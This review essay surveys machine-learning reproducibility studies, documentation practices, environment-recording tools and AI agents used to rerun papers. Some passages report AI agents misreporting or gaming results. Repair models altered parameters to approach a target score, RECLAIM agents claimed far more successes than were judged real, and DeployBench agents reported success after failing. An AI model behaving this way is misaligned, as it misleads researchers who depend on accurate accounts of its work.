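Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, records the score each submitted notebook earned, so a later run can be checked against it. In *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility*, Jin, Wang and Nie (2026) reran 12,106 notebooks, the oldest from 2016, using a recent version of Kaggle's container image. All of them had once run successfully on Kaggle in ten minutes or less, using only the competition's data.

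The team ran each notebook up to ten times and counted it as reproducible if a statistical test found no difference between the new scores and the original one. If every run gave the same score, that score had to be within 10% of the original. This standard is fairly lenient because the test is less likely to detect a difference when the scores vary a lot. However, Kaggle keeps many of its test sets private, so the team had to calculate scores on other data, which may explain some mismatches.

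| Outcome of the run | Matched the score | Did not match |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1,271 | 636 |
| At least one error | 1,900 | 8,002 |
| Timed out or saved no output | 0 | 297 |

Only 26% of the notebooks matched their original score, and only 16% ran without errors. A notebook can match despite an error if, for example, the error is in a cell that draws a chart and doesn't affect the predictions. A third of the notebooks that ran without errors gave a different score or no usable predictions. Measuring reproducibility by error-free runs would therefore have missed most of the notebooks that matched and included hundreds that did not.

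Jin and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the failed notebooks to work with current packages, in up to 16 rounds of changes. Of the 8,210 notebooks they tried to repair, 40.1% became reproducible with GPT-5.2 and 44.9% with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b. This raised the share of all 12,106 notebooks that matched from 26% to 53% and 57%, respectively. Installing older packages from around each notebook's submission date lowered the share from 26% to 12%.

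However, repairing a notebook can change the experiment. When two people compared a sample of notebooks before and after repair, they judged 71.5% of those changed by GPT-5.2 to be functionally equivalent, and 52.7% of those changed by GPT-OSS-120b. Nearly half of the repairs judged not equivalent came from a step in which the model could alter parameters to bring the score closer to the target. If a program reaches the target score only after such changes, the result is little evidence of whether the original code was sound.

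Even a faithful repair could give a noticeably different score. One notebook crashed because its class labels started at 1, and newer versions of the package XGBoost require them to start at 0. After GPT-5.2 renumbered the labels, the notebook scored 0.938, compared with 0.875 originally. The difference was within the 10% limit.

For research papers, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, set a stricter test. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and fixed one result from each in advance, with a tolerance and a limit on GPU time. Four AI agents then tried each paper once. The best agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had the following results:

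| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code | 33 | 4 (12%) |

Across all four agents, a separate language model judged 73 of 400 attempts successful, based on the logs and output. The agents themselves claimed 128 successes. The failures do not show that the papers were wrong, and a stronger agent or a patient researcher could probably reproduce more of them. Unsuccessful attempts used only 29% of their allotted GPU time on average, and Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost.

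*PaperDoctor* (2026), which also used automated reproduction, found that reproductions of prominent ICML papers ran much more often than reproductions of a group of papers written by AI, but matched the reported number much less often once they ran. Of 167 planned reproductions of the ICML papers, 132 ran and 19 matched. Of 86 planned for the AI-written papers, 18 ran and 13 matched. The share of all planned reproductions that matched was similar, at 11% for the ICML papers and 15% for the AI-written ones.

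Experiments that depend on a company's model had the lowest success rate. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* covers 18 studies that used OpenAI's models and shared artifacts, all from two 2024 conferences. Only five were complete enough to run. None of the five fully reproduced its published results, though two seemed to partly reproduce them.

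### Reaching the same conclusion

Gundersen and colleagues counted a result as reproduced if it led to the same conclusion, even if the numbers differed. They selected the ten most-cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, then excluded eight that required new data or special hardware. Of the remaining 22 papers, seven had public code and data. The other 15 had public data but no public code, so the team wrote the code itself. It spent at most 40 hours on each paper and did not contact the authors.

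The team defined an experiment as one run of one method on one dataset, so a paper could contain dozens. They counted a paper as reproduced if every experiment the team completed supported the original conclusion, and as partly reproduced if only some did.

| Public material | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No experiment completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
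| Data only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code and data (86%) and five of the 15 that shared only data (33%). Both rates are very uncertain because there were so few papers. Their 95% confidence intervals, calculated by the same method Coakley and colleagues use, are about 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.06 for the difference. The evidence of a difference is stronger when only full reproductions are counted, which the team achieved for five of the seven papers and one of the 15 (p = 0.004).

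However, "reproduced" covers only the experiments the team completed. One paper with code and data counts as reproduced although the team completed only one of its ten experiments. The team completed every experiment for only three papers, none of which had shared code. The team stopped work on four papers because parts of the code were missing and had to be rewritten.

Gundersen and colleagues conclude that sharing code and data greatly improves the chance of reproduction. This is plausible because code shows details that a paper's description leaves unclear. But authors who share code may also be more careful in other ways, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of sharing from the effect of that care.

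The two rates also underlie Coakley and colleagues' estimate that 64% of empirical papers from 2024 are reproducible. That year, 64% of papers had open code and data, and another 27% had open data only:

0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% ≈ 64%

The estimate would be about 35% if both rates were at the bottom of their confidence intervals and about 78% if both were at the top, though either extreme is unlikely. A further problem is that the calculation assumes rates from 22 famous papers, published between 2012 and 2016, apply to ordinary conference papers from 2024.

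### How many failures come from the environment?

Studies of failed reruns use different categories for the causes, and the share of failures they attribute to the environment depends heavily on which code they tested.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, collected 7,553 problems that users reported on GitHub with the code for 1,149 machine learning papers. At each conference they covered, 52% to 59% of the reports described a "silent wrong setup", such as a released configuration that did not match the paper. Users reported these problems more often than crashes. The data cannot show how often research code fails, because the study included only papers with at least one reported problem.

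They also checked 89 problems that an AI agent had found by reading repositories. The table compares those with the causes found in three other studies.

| Study | What the researchers classified | Attributed to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Gundersen and colleagues | 69 problems in 22 papers | 1 case of unavailable hardware or software (1%) |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | 299 failed attempts by AI agents | 24 build or dependency failures (8%) |
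| Li and colleagues | 89 problems found by an agent | 23 gaps in dependencies or environment (26%) |
| Jin and colleagues | A sample of crashed notebooks | 55% library problems and 39% other environment problems |

The share is highest for the Kaggle notebooks because Jin and colleagues chose only notebooks that had run before and used no outside data. Missing data and incomplete code could therefore explain few of the crashes, and most of what had changed was the software.

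In the study by Gundersen and colleagues, the environment was much less likely to cause problems because the team wrote new code for 15 of the 22 papers and so had no old program to get working. Half of the 69 problems were unclear, missing or incorrect information in the article, 18 concerned the code and 14 the data. Three kinds of data problem appeared only in papers that the team could not reproduce: the dataset online differed from the one in the paper (five cases), the authors had not explained how they divided the data into training, validation and test sets (four), and they had used part of a dataset without specifying which part (one). Missing random seeds appeared only in papers that the team reproduced.

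Gundersen and colleagues say they did not find computing infrastructure important for reproducibility. Their study is a weak test of this because they excluded papers that needed special hardware and accepted results with different numbers as long as the conclusion held. Infrastructure may well matter to someone who needs the old program to run or to give the same score.

The 8% in Salunkhe and colleagues' study may be too low. In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Without a human reproduction on the same computers, Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had made a mistake or the seeds and hardware had changed the result. If the environment caused all 76, its share would be about a third. Some build failures also depended on the test computer. In five cases, the agent could not install a package because no ready-made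 version existed for the cluster's Arm processors.

Momeni and colleagues gave some participants a ready-made environment, which tests the environment's effect more directly than classifying errors afterwards. Among participants using the improved documentation, those with the ready-made environment had 72% fewer errors per session. This is a rough estimate, because the groups were small and did not all work on the same methods. It suggests that when code is already known to work, most of the errors people encounter come from setting it up.

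The main obstacles to running the security artifacts in *From Runnable to Verifiable* were often basic. Five artifacts lacked a dependency list in the expected place, and two had lists that the standard Python installer could not use. Four needed outside services or data as well as the missing packages.

### What repositories leave out

Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers published between 2020 and 2025, along with any repositories the papers linked to. Of these papers, 572 (89%) did not mention the hardware, and only 33 (5%) supported Docker, a widely used program for building and running container images. Of 477 links to code or other material, 19 were broken or private and 64 led to incomplete or unrunnable artifacts.

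Siddiq and colleagues read the repositories but did not run them, so they probably missed some failures. In a test described in Matter, 90% of repositories passed when a program checked for missing packages without running any code, but only 38% passed when the packages had to load in the actual environment.

About a third of the 640 papers lacked version information for a dataset, model or package. The share rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. Half of the 2025 papers with artifact badges also lacked this information. The rise may be partly due to a change in the sample, which from 2024 came mainly from three leading software engineering conferences.

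Missing hardware details matter less when a study uses a model hosted by a company, because the company chooses the hardware. Prompts and settings matter more, but 199 papers did not give their exact prompt templates, and 88 did not document settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

Salunkhe and colleagues found other gaps in the NeurIPS 2025 papers. They could take the required GPU time directly from only 20 of their 100 papers and estimated it for the rest. Of the 687 papers whose releases they classified, 44% had code but no trained model, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to train the model again. For seven papers in the benchmark, the model card or configuration file gave a different setting from the paper, so a rerun that followed the released files exactly could test the wrong thing.

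Some requirements would not appear in a list of packages. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes scripts that look for data in folders on the author's computer, such as a personal Dropbox folder. Other scripts run only in Stata, a commercial statistics program that the person repeating the analysis may not have.

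## Why do checklists, cards and badges leave out the runtime environment?

The table compares how the 2026 NeurIPS checklist, the Hugging Face model card template and the Functional and Reproduced badges treat each layer of the runtime environment. "Tested once" means the program ran for an evaluator with that layer in place, on whatever machine the evaluator had.

| Layer | Reproducibility checklist | Model card | Artifact badge |
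|---|---|---|---|
| Packages the code imports | Asked for, if authors release code | Optional, without versions | Tested once |
| Transitive dependencies | Absent by name | Absent | Tested once |
| Numerical libraries, such as CUDA and cuDNN | Absent by name | Absent | Tested once |
| Operating system | Absent by name | Absent | Tested once |
| GPU driver | Absent by name | Absent | Tested once |
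| Processor or GPU | Asked for, by type | Optional | Tested once, perhaps on another model |
| Run settings | Hyperparameters asked for; seeds and precision absent by name | Optional | Tested once |
| Remote services | Asked for, as the version of any existing model | Absent | Tested once, while the service lasts |

NeurIPS guidance on released code mentions the exact environment, which a careful author could read as including every layer marked "absent by name". Some venues, such as AAAI, ask for more. The badge covers the most layers, but there is no record of them after a successful test unless somebody writes one.

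### An invented paper that stops running

Suppose that in 2024 a team fine-tunes a small language model to sort news articles by topic and submits the paper to a conference that uses the NeurIPS checklist questions and awards badges. The team answers "Yes" to every question that applies. Under computing resources, it writes that each run took three hours on one 24-gigabyte GPU. Its repository contains the data, the training script, the exact command and a requirements file that lists six packages but gives a version number only for PyTorch.

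The team also completes every section of the model card, including the hyperparameters and the error rate for each topic. It enters "PyTorch" in the software field. A month after acceptance, an evaluator installs the six packages, runs the command and gets nearly the same accuracy as the paper. The paper earns the Functional and Reproduced badges.

Two years later, a student types the same command. The installer has installed the newest versions of the five other packages, and the script crashes because the package that manages training has renamed an option. The student guesses which older version to use. That version depends on a package for splitting text into tokens that the team never listed, and the installer adds an incompatible release. After the student fixes this, training stops again because the team's version of PyTorch includes no code for the student's newer GPU. A newer PyTorch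 supports the GPU but does not work with the old training package.

The student needed the versions of the training and token packages, the GPU model, and the CUDA version that the team had used. None of the documents included these, although every answer was honest. The evaluator succeeded without them because the newest packages were still the ones the team had used. The student could rewrite the script for current packages, but would then be running a different program.

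### Documents with other purposes

Model cards are for people who want to use a model, which explains why the template has a field for minimum hardware and none for the driver on the training machine. But Hugging Face also intends the training section to help readers repeat the training, and users need to know software versions too. Someone only loading the invented team's finished model could have run into the same conflict over the token package.

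Checklists mostly concern the text of a paper, which is a poor place for version numbers. Benureau and Rougier (2018), in *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate*, point out that authors try to explain their main ideas simply, and that the details needed to repeat the work clutter the explanation. But limited space is no longer much of a reason to leave those details out. NeurIPS limits papers to nine pages in 2026, not counting the checklist or the technical appendices. The appendices can be any length, and authors can also upload a ZIP file. A complete package list would fit easily, but no checklist question specifically requires one.

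Clearer writing does not necessarily solve the problem either. In the trial by Momeni and colleagues, participants rated the clarity of the instructions 2.94 out of 5 for ordinary repositories and 3.42 for those with improved documentation, but their rating for the clarity of the set-up rose only from 2.83 to 2.95.

### Memory and yes-or-no answers

Authors complete a checklist when they submit the paper, by which time some experiments may be months old. Benureau and Rougier note that researchers upgrade their systems and libraries over time, and that different figures in one paper often come from different versions of the code. An author can probably remember which GPU the team used, but nobody remembers the versions of the hundred or more packages a deep learning project normally uses, because the installer chose most of them. *Sustainable computational science*, an article about the journal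 *ReScience*, also blames the complexity of modern software and the tedium of recording everything a scientist does at a computer.

Authors' reporting habits fit this explanation. After NeurIPS introduced its checklist, far more papers named their hardware, but only slightly more named a package and its version. The model card that a training program generated automatically, however, listed exact library versions.

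The answer format is also part of the reason. NeurIPS acknowledges that "the true answer is often more nuanced" than "Yes" or "No". The justification with each answer is too short to list a hundred version numbers, but it can name a file that does. A more serious weakness is that one answer can cover several things. A team that supplied everything except the environment can give the same "Yes" to the question about data and code as a team that supplied it all.

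### Drivers, hardware and reviewers' time

Authors cannot ship the whole runtime environment with their code. The GPU is hardware, and a container image cannot supply a working driver because part of the driver runs inside the operating system's kernel, and a container uses the kernel of its host. Authors can still describe the environment, and the GPU model and driver version fit on one line.

Without details of the runtime environment, researchers may be unable to explain why two runs differ. *ORBIT-FMIB* (2026), a study of the protein language model ESM-2, reports that an independent replication did not find its main effect at a comparable size. In a follow-up test of the single measurement with the largest discrepancy, repeated runs on the same device agreed with each other, but the gap between the two environments remained. The GPU, the driver or the choice of low-level routines may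 be responsible, though one measurement is not enough to establish the cause.

The discrepancy in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) was much smaller. Two executions of the same evaluations gave matching verdicts in 99.49% of runs. The researchers had not inspected the first machine's software and logs for this comparison, so they could not isolate the cause of the mismatches.

Reviewers rarely discover missing details before publication because they have "no budget to rerun experiments", as Keita and Homan put it. Artifact committees do run code, but that may not be enough. Keita and Homan cite a study by Olszewski and colleagues, which found that only 40% of nearly 750 machine learning papers from four security conferences had artifacts, and that 44% of the available artifacts ran. Introducing artifact committees made no statistically significant difference to whether artifacts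 were available or worked.

Committees may also care more about reuse than about exact results. Keita and Homan describe a 2023 panel on systems research whose members agreed that evaluators should check whether others can obtain and reuse an artifact, rather than whether its numbers match exactly. Evaluators with that aim have little reason to record details of the runtime environment, such as the driver version.

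### The assumption behind the 2019 checklist

Part of the gap comes from the design of the NeurIPS programme. Pineau and colleagues assumed that any change in the analytical tools, such as a different computer, was "small enough as to be negligible". They also avoided prescribing any software or infrastructure, although they mentioned Docker and thought that standardising such tools would make sharing easier.

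The assumption is reasonable for a large improvement in accuracy, which usually survives a change of GPU, but risky for an improvement of half a percentage point. It also concerns only how much the numbers change, and the student with the invented paper got no numbers at all. Pineau and colleagues evidently considered the computer relevant, since their checklist has an item on computing infrastructure.

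Their reluctance to prescribe tools is easier to defend. Authors at NeurIPS use very different equipment, including robots, and the conference was only beginning to ask for code. But without an agreed format, each team decides how detailed its list of dependencies should be.

### The case against rerunning code

These omissions matter less if rerunning old code has little scientific value, as Drummond (2009) argues in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*. Drummond calls re-execution "replicability" and considers it a poor substitute for reproducing a result by different means, because a second experiment provides more support the more it differs from the first.

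Drummond's example is the speed of light. In 1671 the astronomer Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and proposed that light took time to cross the distance. Many scientists preferred explanations involving Jupiter and its moons. Repeating Rømer's timings could not have ruled those out. More than fifty years later, Bradley found shifts in the apparent positions of stars that a finite speed of light could also explain. This convinced most scientists, because nothing peculiar to Jupiter's moons could have affected the stars.

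Drummond applies the argument to machine learning in a shorter version of it. Suppose an experiment suggests that unlabelled examples can improve a classifier. Rerunning the same program adds no support for that idea, but finding the same benefit with other algorithms, datasets and machines does. On this view, leaving out the driver version does little harm.

Drummond also argues in *Reproducible research* (2017) that reviewers who have to check code will spend less time thinking critically about the paper. Many papers attract few or no citations, so he expects that nobody would use most of the submitted code. He does not object to sharing software for other reasons, but he opposes making it a condition of publication.

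The best-known evidence on reproducing papers without their code is Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019). Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 and succeeded with 63.5% of them. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, even if the numbers differed somewhat.

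Raff then tested which of 26 features were associated with successful reproduction. Papers were more likely to be reproducible if they specified their hyperparameters or if he needed fewer readings to implement them. He reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. He found no significant relationship between reproducibility and whether the paper named any of its computing resources (p = 0.26) or whether the authors had released code (p = 0.21). Gundersen and colleagues also found that reproducibility correlated more strongly with the quality of data documentation than with the quality of code documentation.

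These results support Drummond's view that a good description matters more than a preserved program, but they are weaker evidence that the environment is unimportant. Raff wrote new code for his own machines, so he did not need the original package versions, and they were not among his 26 features. He was also the only person implementing the papers, and he chose them according to his interests. Some described well-known algorithms that he could look up in lecture notes. He excluded any paper if he had seen its code before he managed to reproduce it, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

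Raff never reproduced a paper that required a computing cluster, although he had access to one. He suggests that papers may leave out necessary details about how the cluster connects its machines and schedules their work, but he did not have the data to test this.

Raff and Farris (2022) argue in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* that released code can do harm. Their main example is word2vec, a widely used method for representing words as numbers. Researchers studied it using the original program or direct translations of it, and six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the program did not follow the procedure described in the paper. Raff and Farris argue that without the program, failed attempts to implement the paper would have forced its authors to correct the description. They accept that they have no good experiment to test this, and they do not oppose open-source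 code in general.

AI agents have recently made reimplementation much less work. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 papers in economics and political science. The agents could not see the papers, their results or their code. They wrote new programs in Python, although most of the original analyses used Stata or R. For the three best agents, 85% to 91% of the regression coefficients had the same sign as in the paper. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients were within 1.96 original standard errors of the published values.

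The agents had replaced nearly the whole software environment, and most findings still held. This is strong evidence for Drummond's side, but Kohler and colleagues used only papers that other researchers had already verified as reproducible. Regressions are also usually less sensitive to their environment than neural network training is.

### Finding out why two results differ

Peng (2012) defended re-execution in *Reproducible Research*, a reply to an earlier version of Drummond's longer article, while agreeing with nearly all of Drummond's objections. He added that a fraudster could easily make a fraudulent result reproducible, but he valued code and data because anyone who doubts a finding can use them to examine it.

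Suppose a researcher's reimplementation scores 88% when the paper reports 91%, a gap too large for ordinary variation between runs. The researcher reruns the original program in its original environment. If it scores 91%, the gap comes from some difference between the two experiments, and the researcher can compare them step by step. If it scores 88%, the released files probably don't match the ones behind the published number. But if nobody knows the original environment, a score of 88% could also come from a changed package, and the researcher can't tell which is the cause.

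Benureau and Rougier demonstrate the problem with a program that takes ten random steps of +1 or −1. They fixed the random seed, so the program gives the same output every time it runs on the same installation. However, the walk ends at −2 in Python 3.2 and at 0 in Python 3.3, because the newer version generates random choices differently. Someone who did not know the original version could look for a mistake in the program or its description, even though both are correct. Benureau and Rougier therefore recommend recording the exact version used and including more information than seems necessary.

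A mismatch between reimplementations can be informative even without the original code. *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary* (2021) argues that if different people build different models from the same text, the text may be ambiguous. It describes how Wilensky and Rand rebuilt a simulation by Axelrod and Hammond and at first got different results. The results became nearly identical after they added some finer details of the original model. But a mismatch alone does not show which detail is missing.

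The original code makes that detail easier to find. To explain their agents' errors, Kohler and colleagues had a language model compare each agent's program with the authors' code. They traced most errors to methods the papers had not fully specified. The word2vec example is another reason to keep the code, because nobody could have shown that the program differed from the paper without both.

An investigator can compare two programs by reading them without the old environment, but usually needs that environment to find a cause like the change in Python. Drummond's objection to burdening reviewers is weaker here, because only people investigating a disagreement need to rerun anything. Rerunning the code is often the quickest way to start, though not for models that took months to train. Raff's longest successful reimplementation took four and a half years of intermittent work. If the student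 knew what to install, rerunning the invented paper's experiment would take three hours on one GPU.

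## What records would let someone else run the experiment again?

The team behind the invented paper could have spared the student most of the guessing by running two commands. `pip freeze` lists the version of every installed Python package, and Nvidia's `nvidia-smi` shows the GPU model and driver version. The team needed to run both on the training machine at the time of the experiment, because upgrades change the output. Other records contain more than version numbers, and some include the software itself.

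### Requirements files, lockfiles and recipes

A requirements file lists the packages that the team chose to name. This one asks for a particular version of pandas, a Python package for working with tables:

```
pandas==2.2.2
```

Pandas needs the numerical package NumPy, but this file does not specify which version of NumPy to install. Someone who used the file in May 2024 got NumPy 1.26. In July, the same file installed NumPy 2.0, which had removed some old names, such as `np.Inf`, so any script that used them crashed.

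A lockfile gives the exact version of everything, including the transitive dependencies. A program such as uv or pip-tools writes it (the hashes are shortened here):

```
numpy==1.26.4                 --hash=sha256:...
pandas==2.2.2                 --hash=sha256:...
python-dateutil==2.9.0.post0  --hash=sha256:...
pytz==2024.1                  --hash=sha256:...
six==1.16.0                   --hash=sha256:...
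tzdata==2024.1                --hash=sha256:...
```

A hash is a value calculated from a file's contents, and the installer rejects a download whose hash does not match the recorded one. This lockfile does not specify the exact version of Python, the system libraries, the driver or the hardware. For deep learning, a lockfile can cover some of the numerical libraries, because the standard PyTorch package for Linux installs cuDNN and much of CUDA as Python packages.

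Working out package versions after an experiment is much harder than recording them at the time. Dhekne cites research in which tools that reconstructed dependencies from project files missed some packages or got their versions wrong. Jin and colleagues had to infer package versions for their Kaggle notebooks from the submission dates, and fewer notebooks matched their original scores with the inferred versions than with current ones.

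A container recipe, usually a Dockerfile, adds Python and the operating system's libraries:

```
FROM python:3.11-slim
COPY requirements.lock .
RUN pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.lock
```

Building from this recipe next year will probably give a different image, even though the lockfile fixes the packages. `python:3.11-slim` is a label that its maintainers move to a new image whenever they update Python 3.11 or the system libraries. Many recipes also install system packages without specifying versions, so they get whichever versions are current that day. If a download is no longer available, the build fails. Even if the software is identical, the files can have new timestamps, which keep the two images from matching byte for byte.

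### Archived images, Nix and run logs

To avoid rebuilding, a team can archive the finished image and publish its digest, a hash that changes if anything in the image changes. Wang, Nilsson and colleagues (2026) did this in *JunoBench* for a collection of 111 crashes from Kaggle notebooks. They built their image on Kaggle's and archived the result so that it would not depend on Kaggle keeping the original. They also published the recipe for anyone who wants to change the environment. Even with the image, they reproduced and fixed only 37 of the 93 crashes they examined in their second batch. Most of the others failed because the data were missing or inaccessible.

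An archived container image still depends on the host's driver. For this reason, a computing group at RMIT University maintains several images for its shared GPUs. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup. The driver supports CUDA up to version 13.0, and the images use CUDA 12.1, 12.4 and 13.0. When the group installs a new driver, it publishes new images and keeps the old ones. A proposed health check would record the driver and CUDA versions each time a researcher starts a container. The group aims for a correct environment in at least 99% of starts but has not reported the actual rate.

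Functional package managers, such as Nix and Guix, make rebuilding software more reliable. Nix treats a build as a function, in which the same inputs should give the same output. Each package's recipe declares its source code, compiler, libraries and build steps. Nix calculates a hash from all of these and includes it in the name of the folder where it installs the package, so a version built with another compiler goes into a different folder. If a lockfile fixes the revision of the whole package collection and the sources are still available, someone can rebuild the same software years later. Two builds may still differ slightly, for instance if a compiler writes the date into a program. On an ordinary Linux machine, the software also relies on the host's kernel and driver, which the lockfile doesn't fix. Nix takes effort to learn, and a researcher who needs a package outside the collection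 has to write its recipe.

Programs such as MLflow and Weights & Biases create run logs, which save hyperparameters, measurements and system information as a model trains. These logs can include details that a container image doesn't fix, such as the seed entered on the command line and the GPU used. But they only describe the software and don't include a copy of it.

| Record | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
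|---|---|---|
| Requirements file | Packages and versions the team named | Transitive dependencies and every lower layer |
| Lockfile | Exact version of every package | Python itself, system libraries, driver, hardware |
| Container recipe | Steps for building the software environment | What those steps will install later; driver, hardware |
| Archived image with digest | Every file in the image, including system libraries | Kernel, driver, hardware, remote services |
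| Nix or Guix | Packages, libraries, compilers and build steps | Usually the kernel and driver; hardware, remote services |
| Run log | Nothing, but it can describe every layer | The software itself |

A lockfile, an archived image and a run log work well together. The log identifies the GPU and driver, the image supplies the software, and the lockfile is still readable if the image is lost.

### Bills of materials and Modelstamp

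Companies also keep machine-readable inventories of their software, mainly for security. A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions in a standard format, such as SPDX or CycloneDX, so that a company can quickly find every product containing a library with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and training details.

*Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) proposes a similar record for models that traces which model each one came from. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model would inherit most of its record and write only the changes, which should reduce mistakes. Such an inventory doesn't install the packages it lists, and it is only as complete as the information entered. Its package list is useful for a rerun if it gives the exact versions from the training machine, in which case it serves much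 the same purpose as a lockfile.

Dhekne's Modelstamp, a Python library released in 2026, reads software versions from the machine when someone saves a model. It writes a small file next to the model with the model's hash, the Python version, the platform and the versions of up to nine packages. Before loading the model, Modelstamp checks the hash and compares the recorded versions with the current ones. If a relevant package has changed, by default it warns the user and still loads the model.

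In 14 tests with deliberate changes, Modelstamp reported what it should have. It detected an update of scikit-learn from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2 and ignored changes to six unrelated packages. These tests show that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules catch most problems in practice. The nine packages it tracks do not include PyTorch or TensorFlow, and it records neither the GPU driver nor the CUDA version. It also does not determine whether a difference matters, so a user has to check by running the model on examples with known outputs and comparing the results.

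### Evidence that the run took place

A team could archive a perfect image and still report a number from a different run, or one that no run produced. Two proposals from 2026 would make authors supply evidence of the run itself.

Hicsonmez and colleagues want reviewers to check authors' logs and recalculate their scores. Each check would get a published rating of consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable. Authors could ask for an exemption, for instance if their data are private or their output files are too large.

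Comparing logs would expose a number that no run produced, unless the authors also forged the log. It would not reliably expose leakage, a manipulated dataset or a program that looks up the right answers. Recalculating the scores would miss forged outputs. A paper could also pass both checks even if nobody else could install its software. Hicsonmez and colleagues considered a stronger check, with an independent server running the authors' code and a language model looking for tricks such as hard-coded results. They decided that the server would cost too much to host and secure in the near future.

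Keita and Homan object to ordinary logs because authors decide what to record and which runs to share, and can edit the files afterwards. Their program, K-Veritas, makes later edits detectable. When authors put `kveritas run` in front of their usual command, the program hashes the source files before and after the run, saves everything the code prints, and measures processor, memory and GPU use every second. It then calculates one hash over the whole record and sends only that hash to an outside service, which signs it with a key the authors never hold. If anyone changes even one character of the record, the signature no longer matches.

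Keita and Homan print the record of a small language model with 15 million parameters that trained for 2 hours and 23 minutes on an RTX 5060 Ti GPU. The record includes the seed, the final validation loss of 1.1907 and the number of runs the authors started under the program K-Veritas, which was one. This count makes it harder to run an experiment twenty times and report only the best result, although authors can still do extra runs outside the program. The signed archive of source files would help someone rebuild the experiment, but the printed fields give the software environment only as a hash. Comparing hashes can show that two environments differ, but not which package changed.

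The signature proves only that a program printed certain numbers, so the paper's claims about what they mean could still be false. An author could write a script that keeps a GPU busy and then prints invented results. Anyone who controls the operating system can feed K-Veritas false measurements, and anyone who steals the signing key can sign any record. A badly designed experiment also gets a valid signature. Keita and Homan acknowledge all this and argue that faking a result would at least take more than editing a text file. They estimate that conferences could require such records in three to eight years.

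### Can AI agents rebuild a missing environment?

If agents could reliably work out a missing environment, authors would have less need to record it. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can, using 51 tasks based on papers from 2008 to 2025. For each task, an agent received the paper, the code and a new virtual machine without GPU drivers, and was not allowed to use Docker. It had 10 to 60 minutes to get the software working. A hidden test then ran a small version of one of the paper's experiments, such as a single epoch of training. The researchers had first completed all 51 tasks themselves, so they knew the tasks were possible.

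GPT-5.3-Codex passed 51.0% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 47.1% and Gemini-3.1-Pro 27.5%, while Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4-Mini each passed about 10%. Stronger models released since then would probably do better. All five did worse on the ten tasks with code from 2011 to 2018, though ten tasks are too few to measure the gap well.

In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own, and in 60 of those it reported success. One agent, for example, reported success after installing a fine-tuning library and trying it on a toy model. The paper's real training script then crashed because a Hugging Face package was missing.

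How well AI agents reproduce papers depends heavily on the test. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the top agent scored 100% on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents rerun the code released with papers, and that the next four each scored 97.4%. The program that connects the model to the computer also affects the score. GPT-5.4 scored about 44 percentage points higher with one such program than with another. CORE-Bench contains only papers already known to be reproducible from their code, so these scores don't show how agents would do on the many incomplete releases. Salunkhe and colleagues tested agents on NeurIPS papers as released, and even the best agent failed on most of those with complete releases. More computing time would not necessarily have helped. In the 48 attempts with the largest allowance, 96 hours on an H100 GPU, the agents used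 6.2% of that time, and one attempt succeeded.

Success rates also depend on how strict the check is. The agent Repo2Run has a reported success rate of 86%, but it counts a repository as ready once the testing tool can find the tests, whether or not they run. *SetupX* (2026) uses a stricter procedure, in which one agent searches the finished environment for faults and a second runs its own commands to confirm or reject each one. According to Matter, common measures of success differed from this kind of independent check by 23 to 52 percentage points.

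### Agents as artifact evaluators

Committees that award badges could use agents for the tedious installation work. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, tried this on security papers that use AI. Their agent prepared a working environment for 28% of the artifacts that people had already managed to run. When it failed, it left its container and an error log for a human expert to continue from.

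In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found ACM's badge definitions too vague to apply consistently, so they interviewed 20 people with experience of artifacts and wrote a detailed scoring guide. When two of the researchers used a draft of the guide on 24 artifacts, they agreed on the final badge for only 54.2% of them, and the team revised the guide again. Their agent, ArtifactCopilot, then applied the finished guide to 60 artifacts from software engineering conferences. It chose the same badge level as the human reviewers 70.56% of the time and cost about 13 US cents per artifact.

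When the ArtifactCopilot agent judged an artifact good enough for the Functional badge, the human reviewers agreed 98.55% of the time, but it missed 29% of the artifacts they considered functional and about half of those they considered reusable. A committee could therefore accept its approvals and have people review the rest. Agreement may be lower elsewhere, because the human reviewers were the researchers themselves and used the same guide as the agent.

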